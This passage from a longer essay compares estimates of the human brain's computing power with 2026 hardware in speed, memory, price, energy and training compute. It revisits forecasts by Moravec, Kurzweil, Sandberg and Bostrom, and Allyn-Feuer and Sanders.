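| Mass | 7.6 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Synapses | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Cortical area (ignores the cerebellum) | 9.3 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

In the wide sense, if half of the cerebellum takes part in thought, every measure leaves between 4.4 and 4.9, a little under half of the original estimate. The measures agree partly because they all use the same guess that the senses and movement take up 52% of the cortex. The synapse measure would leave 5.7 if vision took up 15% of the cortex instead of 27%, and 3.4 if vision took up 40%.

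The best measure depends on how the 10^15 estimate was made. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate is mostly a count of synaptic events, so the synapse row fits it best. Removing the body in the narrow sense then reduces the estimate by about 14%, and in the wide sense by about 55%. If updating the neurons takes most of the computing, the neuron row is the better measure. With Izhikevich's simple model, at 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the cerebellum alone would take 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s and the cortex only 2 × 10^14. But a granule cell with five synapses needs much less computation than a cortical neuron with 10,000, so using the same figure for both probably overstates the reduction from removing the body.

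Shiller's range of 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s is hard to reach this way. Only one entry in the table is below 10^14, and it requires counting by neurons, assigning the whole cerebellum to the body and also excluding the senses. No measure gives a figure near 10^13, which would require 99% of the brain's computing to have nothing to do with thought.

Estimates based on the tissue needed for a particular ability are lower. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* estimates that the areas specialised for language make up about 6% of the cortex, or three of its roughly fifty standard divisions. Counted by synapses, that is about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is within Shiller's range. But thinking also uses memory, planning and attention, which depend on other regions, and the language areas also help control the body, for example during speech.

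All these reductions are small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate. Leaving out body control in the wide sense, measured by synapses, divides both ends of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, by about 2.2. The resulting range, 4.5 × 10^12 to 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, still spans a factor of 10,000. Even the largest reduction in the table, a factor of 11, is much smaller than the factor of 100 between the middle of the range and either end.

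Shiller supposes, for example, that the world's AI chips can perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s in 2050 and that 0.1% of this, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, goes to digital minds. That is enough for 20 million minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Subtracting the share of synapses devoted to the body and the senses raises the number to about 45 million, while across Carlsmith's range it varies from 200,000 to 2 billion.

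## Whether computer hardware has caught up

Whether computers have caught up with the brain depends on the estimate of the brain's processing power and on which property of the computer is measured. The AI data centre with the most computing power exceeds every common estimate in peak speed. But NVIDIA's newest AI chip uses several times the brain's 20 watts to reach 10^15 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer runs at about a hundredth of its headline speed when it has to fetch scattered data.

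### Raw speed

Four figures cover most of the dispute. Carlsmith's mechanistic range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he thinks 10^15 is probably enough. Treating every neuron as a large pyramidal cell gives roughly 10^21. The table shows each machine's performance as a multiple or fraction of each figure.

| Machine | Precision | FLOP/s | Against 10^13 | Against 10^15 | Against 10^17 | Against 10^21 |
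|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One NVIDIA Rubin chip, peak | 64-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 | 3.3 times | 1/30 | 1/3,000 | 1/30 million |
| One NVIDIA Rubin chip, peak | 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 1,750 times | 17.5 times | 1/6 | 1/57,000 |
| LineShine, scattered data | 64-bit | 2.2 × 10^16 | 2,200 times | 22 times | 1/5 | 1/45,000 |
| LineShine, linear equations | 64-bit | 2.198 × 10^18 | 220,000 times | 2,200 times | 22 times | 1/455 |
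| Colossus 2, peak | 8-bit | 2.2 × 10^21 | 220 million times | 2.2 million times | 22,000 times | 2.2 times |

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by the AI company SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, its chips have the computing power of 1.112 million H100s, an older NVIDIA chip that the industry uses as a unit. Epoch AI took the chip count from a company filing and checked it against satellite images of the cooling equipment. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a larger power supply, but Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* lists it at 818,000 H100s.

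According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is typical for such work. If the speed given for Colossus 2 were too high by that factor, the site would still exceed 10^21 FLOP/s. But the filing describes clusters that came online one after another, and the owner shares the site with other companies. A program that needed 10^21 FLOP/s would take up nearly half of the site even with every chip running at its peak.

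Scientific supercomputers gain less from low-precision arithmetic than AI chips do. A separate test, HPL-MxP, lets machines solve linear equations mostly in low precision and then refine the answer. LineShine is only 3.6 times as fast on this test as on the main one, reaching 7.92 exaflops, because its processors have no special circuits for low-precision arithmetic. El Capitan, an American machine that ranks second on the main list, is 9.2 times as fast and ranks first with 16.7 exaflops, according to TOP500.

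Supercomputing capacity is growing much more slowly than AI computing capacity. The 500 fastest supercomputers together sustained 19.57 exaflops at 64 bits in November 2026, only 4.4% more than six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the slow growth of supercomputing to AI companies buying up memory and other components. Researchers who simulate neurons with 64-bit numbers therefore benefit much less from the AI boom than a comparison at 8 bits suggests.

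### Speed when memory sets the pace

LineShine runs about 100 times slower on HPCG, the test that fetches scattered data, than on linear equations, dropping from 2.198 exaflops to 22 petaflops. That slowdown is typical of large machines. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives both scores for ten machines, and seven of them run 77 to 118 times slower on HPCG. Aurora, in the United States, runs 180 times slower. Japan's Fugaku runs only 28 times slower, so it ranks ninth on the main list but third on HPCG.

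At 22 petaflops, LineShine is still well above 10^15 FLOP/s but below 10^17. The lower speed is the better guide for spiking simulations, because Feng and colleagues' run on LineShine reached only 1.1% of peak.

AI chips also differ in ways that peak speed does not measure. An Epoch AI index measures how many requests a chip can serve at once during a long AI task. Each request comes with 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones, so the index depends heavily on memory size and bandwidth. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language report of the results, world capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. One GB300, a recent NVIDIA chip, serves eight times as many requests as an H200, a much larger advantage than its peak speed would suggest.

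The index is a calculation, however, and when Epoch AI ran a real model, Kimi K3, on the GB300, it measured about half the predicted output. The growth will probably slow too, since Epoch AI expects only a 2.2-fold gain from the GB300 to the Rubin generation.

Memory would also determine the size of a machine built to match the brain. Holding 10^14 one-byte synaptic weights takes about 350 Rubin chips, which have a combined peak of 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 8 bits. That is 6,000 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. Anyone who buys enough fast memory for the synapses therefore also has to pay for and power far more computing capacity than the estimate calls for.

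Large AI sites have this much memory many times over. By NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips would have 12 petabytes of fast memory and a total bandwidth of 800 petabytes per second. At 16 bytes per synapse, the record size Kunkel and colleagues used for fixed weights, the site could hold 7.5 × 10^14 synapses. If 10^15 spikes arrived at synapses every second and each required reading 16 bytes, the program would need 16 petabytes per second, a fiftieth of the site's bandwidth. In practice it would get less than the full bandwidth, because the synapses it reads are scattered in memory.

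### Price

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, or about $16,000 for each 10^15 FLOP/s of peak 8-bit speed. Drexler's petaflop machine cost about $150,000 in 2017, about nine times as much, though part of the difference may arise because the Colossus 2 figure counts operations on shorter numbers. At the Colossus 2 rate, 10^13 FLOP/s costs $160, 10^17 costs $1.6 million and 10^21 costs $16 billion.

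Hardware has therefore become cheap by the middle estimate, at least for programs that run near peak speed. A machine that has to keep all the brain's synapses in fast memory costs much more. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts the price of an AI chip in the tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 each, the 350 chips that could hold 10^14 one-byte weights would cost about $10 million, more than 600 times the price of 10^15 FLOP/s.

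The price of computing is still falling. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year, according to Epoch AI data reported in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. At that rate, the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold in a little under six years.

### The world's computers, counted in brains

Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates computing power from electricity use. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. Sharma divided this by 1.3 to remove cooling and other overhead, then assumed that 5% to 30% of the rest went to the kind of computing AI uses and that the hardware achieved 10^12 FLOP per joule in practice. The result was 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

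He converts this into 10^5 to 10^7 brains, using estimates of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain. The lower end should be 18,000 brains (1.8 × 10^21 divided by 10^17), about a fifth of his figure.

Counting AI chips gives a more recent total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that figure in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* put the total at 20.2 million by the end of March. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so the March total had a peak speed of about 4 × 10^22. If capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year until then, it would have been about 5 × 10^21 in mid-2024. That is within Sharma's range, although he counted sustained rather than peak speed.

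The March stock equals 4 billion brains if each brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, 40 million at 10^15, 400,000 at 10^17 and 40 at 10^21. Sharma stresses that such figures measure physical capacity, and most of the computing he counted for 2024 was not what anyone would call thinking. Shiller, who uses a low brain estimate, thinks computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds and that people's interest in having them and comfort with them will matter more.

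### Energy

If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per watt. The most efficient supercomputer on the Green500 list, KAIROS at the University of Toulouse in France, sustains 73.28 billion FLOP/s per watt at 64 bits. By this measure, the brain is about 680 times as efficient as KAIROS and about 960 times as efficient as LineShine, which achieves 52.07 billion FLOP/s per watt.

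The brain's efficiency advantage is much smaller over AI chips that use low-precision numbers. At 8 bits, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site would have a peak of 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, and the brain is only about seven times as efficient. The table gives the power each machine would need to reach three of the brain estimates.

| Machine | Precision | FLOP/s per watt | Power for 10^13 | Power for 10^15 | Power for 10^17 |
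|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS, sustained | 64-bit | 7.3 × 10^10 | 136 W | 13.6 kW | 1.4 MW |
| Rubin site, peak | 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 6 W | 625 W | 63 kW |
| Rubin site, peak | 8-bit | 7 × 10^12 | 1.4 W | 143 W | 14 kW |
| Rubin site, peak | 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^13 | 0.7 W | 71 W | 7 kW |
| Human brain | not applicable | depends on the estimate | 20 W | 20 W | 20 W |

If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, it achieves 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s per watt. That makes it seven times as efficient as KAIROS, but the Rubin site at 8 bits is 14 times as efficient as the brain. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, it is 700 times as efficient as the Rubin site. Sharma writes that a decade of hardware progress has not changed the brain's lead. This is true for the range he uses, 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, but the Rubin site is more efficient if the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

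The peak figures overstate the chips' efficiency. Sharma's 10^12 FLOP per joule allows for memory traffic, cooling and idle time, and at that rate 10^15 FLOP/s takes a kilowatt, as much power as 50 brains use. The 350 chips with room for 10^14 synapses would draw about 870 kilowatts if each used its share of the 100-megawatt site, as much as 43,000 brains. But a brain needs a body, and a resting adult uses about 83 watts in all, judging by oxygen consumption. That is more than the Rubin site needs for 10^15 FLOP/s at 4 bits.

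The efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has been improving about 1.34-fold a year, according to a 2025 study that Heffernan cites. If that continues, AI hardware will close a sevenfold efficiency gap with the brain in about seven years and a 700-fold gap in about 22. If the brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s, ordinary chips could never match its efficiency, because at body temperature the Landauer limit allows only about 8.4 × 10^20 ordinary 8-bit operations per second on 20 watts.

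### The argument that hardware is still far too expensive

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), gives the most detailed case that computers remain far behind the brain. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They entered the essay in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which had asked how likely it was that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less would exist by 2043. They took the cost requirement to mean less than $25 for an hour of work that a person could do.

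They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and that the hardware of 2023 was about five orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain, in both cost and energy. They expect hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years, because transistors are close to known physical limits and nothing is ready to replace them.

They give an 80% chance that AI will need between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as much computing as they estimate the brain uses. It could need less because engineers are free of some constraints that evolution faced, or more because early versions of a technology tend to be wasteful. Combining this range with their hardware forecast, they put the chance of the cost falling below $25 an hour by 2043 at 16%.

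Colossus 2's price makes it possible to check the cost of an hour directly. Suppose the hardware lasts four years, runs all the time at its 8-bit peak, and uses electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Then 10^15 FLOP/s costs about 46 cents an hour for the equipment and 4 cents for power. The hourly cost for the different estimates is:

- 10^13 FLOP/s: half a cent
- 10^15 FLOP/s: about 50 cents
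- 10^17 FLOP/s: about $50
- 10^20 FLOP/s: about $50,000
- 10^21 FLOP/s: about $500,000

The $25 limit corresponds to about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, the hardware already costs a fiftieth of the limit, but if it takes 10^20, the hardware costs 2,000 times the limit. The disagreement is almost entirely about how much computing power it takes to match the brain, since both sides can use the same hardware prices.

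The forecast of hardware progress matters less, but it now looks somewhat low. At 49% a year, performance per dollar would rise about 400-fold in 15 years, compared with the hundredfold that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed. By 2043, the price of 10^20 FLOP/s would be 880 times lower than in 2026, at about $60 an hour, which is still two or three times the limit. However, three years of data is a short record to extend over seventeen years, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that chipmakers have harder physical limits ahead of them.

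A program that used its hardware inefficiently would change the result in favour of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. If it sustained 1% of the hardware's peak speed, as the simulation on LineShine did, 10^15 FLOP/s would cost $50 an hour instead of 50 cents. Language models waste much less of their hardware's capacity. The trillion-weight Kimi K2.6 needs about 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s of arithmetic to write at the speed of speech, 300 million times less than the lower figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for the brain.

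The cost step is one of ten probabilities that they multiplied to reach their overall forecast of 0.4%. The others include 60% for inventing the algorithms, 40% for AI that learns faster than people do and 70% for avoiding a delay from war. If the cost step were certain instead of 16% likely, the forecast would be 2.5%. Cheaper computing would also make it easier to build enough chips and power stations, a step they consider 46% likely. If both steps were certain, the forecast would be about 5%, still below the 10% to 45% that the contest's judges had given. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number, but reply that each of theirs already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

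### Sandberg and Bostrom's dates

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing to emulate a human brain, using one trend for supercomputers and a slower one for commodity computers. AI Impacts lists their dates for the three levels of detail that workshop participants thought most plausible: networks of spiking neurons, electrophysiology (the electrical activity along the cell's branches) and metabolism. The last two columns of the table use the price of Colossus 2 at 8 bits and project the 49% annual improvement forward from 2026.

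| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Date, supercomputer trend | Date, commodity trend | Cost in 2026 | Year when it would cost $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | $16 million | about 2033 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | $160 billion | about 2057 |
| Metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 | $160 trillion | about 2074 |

The 2019 date was far too early. At Drexler's price for 2017, 10^18 FLOP/s would have cost $150 million, so the price would have had to fall 150-fold in two years to reach $1 million. In 2026, $1 million buys about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 8 bits, a sixteenth of the requirement. For each of the three levels, the recent price trend gives a year between the two that Sandberg and Bostrom derived.

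The first level is closer if only the chips are counted, without racks, networking or buildings. A Rubin chip has a peak of 35 petaflops at 4 bits, so 29 chips reach 10^18, and they would cost about $1 million at $35,000 each. But detailed models of neurons often need higher precision, and a Rubin chip is 530 times slower at 64 bits than at 8, which would add about 16 years to each date in the last column.

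Computers are reaching the forecast speeds sooner than the forecast prices. Five supercomputers sustain at least 10^18 FLOP/s at 64 bits, and in 2026 Feng and colleagues used four-fifths of one of them to simulate as many spiking neurons as a human brain contains. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI's planned Stargate New Mexico would have the power of 5.1 million H100s by 2030, which is about 10^22 FLOP/s at 8 bits. If OpenAI completes it, a machine will reach the speed that Sandberg and Bostrom wanted for electrophysiology three years earlier than they forecast. Kiplinger puts its cost at about $60 billion, 60,000 times their $1 million budget.

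By any measure, computers are still far from simulating the brain's metabolism. Doing so would take 250 times the combined peak speed of all the AI chips that existed in March 2026, and the roadmap's estimate covers only the arithmetic. Nobody yet has the brain measurements that a simulation at either of the finer levels would need.

### Which yardstick gives which answer

For each way of comparing a computer with the brain, there is one estimate of the brain's processing power at which the two would tie. The computer is ahead only if the true figure is lower.

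| Yardstick | Precision | The two tie if the brain needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watts at KAIROS's efficiency | 64-bit, sustained | 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| 20 watts at the Rubin site's efficiency | 8-bit, peak | 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| One Rubin chip | 8-bit, peak | 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| LineShine on scattered data | 64-bit, sustained | 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| $25 an hour at Colossus 2's price | 8-bit, peak | 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
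| LineShine on linear equations | 64-bit, sustained | 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| All of Colossus 2 | 8-bit, peak | 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s |

Carlsmith's 10^15 falls between the second and third rows. If it is right, computers have caught up in speed and price but not in energy. At 10^17, only the two largest installations are ahead of the brain. At 10^13, the brain is ahead only of 64-bit supercomputers, and only in energy. These estimates don't affect the comparison for fast memory, because the number of chips needed to hold the synapses stays the same however little arithmetic the brain turns out to need.

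## Whether enough hardware brings human ability

By Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, hardware as fast as a brain costs about $16,000. Moravec and Kurzweil expected machines with human abilities to appear around the time such hardware became cheap. They argued that computing power sets the pace of AI and that software would follow. Most of their critics doubted that software would follow.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

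Moravec came to the idea through his work on robots. In the early 1970s he found that his laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. He recalled in 2004 that AI researchers generally thought existing computers were fast enough and that only the right theory was missing. He estimated that the brain performs 10^12 operations per second, a million times the speed of the machines he used.

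Moravec's main evidence was the history of the field. He wrote that computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs ran at about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) throughout, because laboratories kept buying cheaper machines, and progress was slow. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and drive vans across the country. He also matched abilities to speeds, with 1 MIPS enough to follow a white line, 100 to follow a road, and 10,000 to find objects in clutter.

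| Made in | Forecaster | Brain's speed (operations/s) | Machine that would match it | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Moravec | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | Moravec | 10^12 | A supercomputer | about 2000 |
| 1988 | Moravec | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | Moravec | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | before 2030 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | A $1,000 computer | about 2020 |

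For his first two dates, Moravec assumed that someone would fund AI on the scale of the Apollo programme or the weapons laboratories, which nobody did. For the 1988 date, he plotted how much computing a dollar had bought over the decades and extended the line to his estimate for the brain. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) says the line reaches that estimate in 2028 and treats this as a date for human-level AI, though Moravec's own 2004 account mentions only a computer matching the brain's power. In a 1995 interview recorded in Elon University's archive of predictions, Moravec went further and said he expected robots to do every job at least as well as people by 2040. Kurzweil expected machines to pass as human in conversation by 2029.

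Moravec's hardware dates have proved quite accurate. At Colossus 2's price per FLOP/s, 10^13 FLOP/s costs $160 and 10^14 costs $1,600, so his 1998 forecast is close. Six years after Kurzweil's date, his 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s still costs $320,000, over 300 times his budget.

The first computers to reach an estimate of the human brain's speed did not have human ability. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers exceeded 10^13 operations per second, Moravec's 1988 estimate for the whole brain. Virginia Tech built one by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Moravec pointed out that robotics researchers could not use these machines, but later machines that AI researchers did use also fell short of human ability.

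### The objection that software is harder

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec at Stanford, doubted in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the computers of 1976 could reach it if someone programmed them well enough, but he granted that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

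In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a pioneer of virtual reality, argued that software does not improve just because hardware does. He described a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It had taken an hour ten years earlier, but it ran overnight on a far faster laptop. The number of files had grown, and the time many programs take grows faster than the amount of data. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks. Large programs accumulate old code that nobody dares to change, and they tend to fail completely when one part is wrong. Lanier saw no evidence that faster chips would overcome these problems without new ideas.

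Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that running a badly designed algorithm on a faster computer only gives the wrong answer sooner.

In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He thought software was also improving exponentially, but more slowly, with programmers' productivity doubling about every six years while the computing a dollar bought doubled every year. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and by 2001, $50 bought one with a vocabulary of 100,000. He proposed copying the brain to create the software of intelligence, and expected detailed models of all its several hundred regions within thirty years. He also argued that such software need not be fragile, because programs that learn can become complex without anyone writing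 the complexity in. He estimated that the genome holds only 23 million bytes of useful information, yet it produces a brain with 100 trillion connections.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned Moravec's evidence. Chess, vision and speech programs had improved along with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power limited progress there. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no reason to expect faster machines to help with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. He admitted that if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines, something else would hold them back.

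Moravec then tried to quantify the trade-off between researchers and computing power. He assumed that 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and use a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same, and that the price of computing halves every year. Each researcher would then have the necessary 10^8 MIPS in year 20, after twenty doublings. Firing all but ten of them and spending the money on ten supercomputers would bring the date forward to year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson answered that the model lacked its most important part, a formula for how the rate of successful experiments depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines.

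Neither forecaster foresaw how the software would be made. Moravec expected engineers to design modules for particular abilities. According to Infobae, summarising a profile in New York magazine, he had regarded the neural networks that Geoffrey Hinton was studying nearby in the 1980s as a dead end. Kurzweil expected the software to come from modelling the brain, but that work has gone slowly, and no whole-brain model can yet think or speak. Language models came instead from training fairly simple networks on a great deal of text with a great deal of computing. That partly vindicates Moravec, who still thought in 2026 that his forecast was roughly on track. Hardware mattered so much because, as Carlsmith observes, training turns computing and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make.

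### Running a model and training it

Training takes far more computing than the forecasts allowed for. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Each training step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so 10^19 FLOP covers about 500 million steps.

A computer that performs 10^11 FLOP/s can label ten pictures per second with this network, about as fast as a person, but would need 10^8 seconds, more than three years, to train it. Developers therefore train the network on a much larger machine for a short time and copy the finished weights to smaller ones. Other tasks can also require far more computation for training than for use. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games against itself, which would take a person about 560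 years of nonstop play at an hour per game.

Moravec foresaw this division of labour in 1998. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into each robot. He put a robot's computer at 10^14 operations per second, so the factory machine would do 10^17. It would need about 32 years to perform 10^26 operations, the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Colossus 2 could perform them in half a day at its peak speed.

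*Hans Moravec*, a wiki page that draws on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the computation needed for training to explain why his machines did not bring human-level AI. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, estimated that running a human-level program takes about 10^16 FLOP/s, not far above Moravec's figures, but that training it takes around 10^33 FLOP. A computer that could only just run the program would take three billion years to train it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that this explanation did not go far enough and that Moravec had no good reason to assume a program needs as much processing power as a brain.

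### A lifetime of computing

People also learn, and they do it on the same hardware that they think with. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, used this to get a much lower figure for training, one of several she compared:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

If Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second is right, a brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP in its first billion seconds, or just under 32 years. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have had about as much computation available for learning as an adult of that age.

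The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth. Moravec guessed that natural intelligence took at most 10^18 survival experiments to evolve, including failures. If a newborn's wiring already holds much of what a network has to learn from data, the lifetime figure is too low. Kurzweil's figure of 23 million bytes suggests that the genome cannot hold much specific knowledge, though a small program can produce a very good way of learning.

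The computing used to train language models offers a test of the figure. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training computing had typically been too high.

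| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | GPT-3 (3 × 10^23) | A model at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 30 times | 10,000 times |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | a third | 100 times |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 1/330 | equal |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 1/3 million | 1/10,000 |

At the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, training GPT-3 took a third of the computing a brain does in a lifetime, or as much as a child's brain has done by about age ten. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but often failed at simple reasoning that a ten-year-old manages. The models of 2026 used up to a hundred lifetimes of computing and far surpass most adults at some tasks. Nothing in particular happened when developers passed one lifetime, about 10^24 FLOP. If the brain instead runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the largest of these models have only now reached one lifetime, and someone who accepts that figure could say the comparison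 is working well.

More computing does not account for most of the improvement since GPT-3. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and better use of data, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it makes training about six times as efficient each year. If that rate had held since 2020, producing a 2026 model with 2020 methods would take about 47,000 times as much computing, or 5 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^26. The rate may have varied over those six years, but even a threefold gain each year would make a difference of more than 700 times.

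The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability therefore falls quickly. At sixfold a year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would need only 10^24 by the middle of 2029. Cotra's estimate of 10^33 operations was based on the methods of 2020, and she expected the requirement to halve only every two to three years. At sixfold a year, it would halve in less than five months and fall from 10^33 in 2020 to 10^26 in 2029.

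### Words heard and tokens read

Language models need much more text than people do. In *Hostages*, the mathematician Ernesto Mordecki (2026) compares the 10^8 to 10^9 words a person encounters by adulthood with the roughly 10^13 words or tokens used to train a large model. He gives no source for the range, but the true number is probably nearer the lower figure. Over 18 years, 10^8 words is about 15,000 a day, or 100 minutes of speech at 150 words per minute, while 10^9 words would take 17 hours of speech every day. At four tokens to three words, 10^13 tokens is 7.5 × 10^12 words, about 75,000 times the lower figure.

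People also learn from what they see and touch. Over a childhood, the cone cells in one eye produce thousands of times more raw data than the text used to train a model. But sight cannot explain the whole difference, because children blind from birth also learn to talk from a few hours of speech a day.

The brain may instead learn more from each word by doing more computation on it. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by age 18, or 6 × 10^15 for each of 10^8 words. A model that takes 10^26 operations to learn from 10^13 tokens uses 10^13 on each, about 600 times less. The brain uses some of its computation for seeing and moving, so the real ratio is smaller. The brain also has far more places to store what it learns, with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses compared with the 10^11 to 10^12 weights that Mordecki gives for the largest networks. Developers can copy text cheaply but have to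 pay for memory and arithmetic, so they have good reason to choose small models and a lot of data, a choice a child doesn't have.

### What the models of 2026 can and cannot do

AI has now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. In November 2026 it produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. In the same month OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One was to find a method for linear programming, the standard technique for dividing limited resources, in which the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

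Ordinary professional work has proved harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but they test judgement that most benchmarks leave out.

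Part of the difference probably comes from how easy it is to check the answer. A program can test a formal proof line by line, so a developer can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. No program reliably recognises the key finding in a pile of data. Success at proofs is also weak evidence that a machine has the processing power of a brain. In 1996 the theorem prover EQP took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer to settle an algebra question that had been open for sixty years. That is about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions, or less than a fifth of a second's work for a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s.

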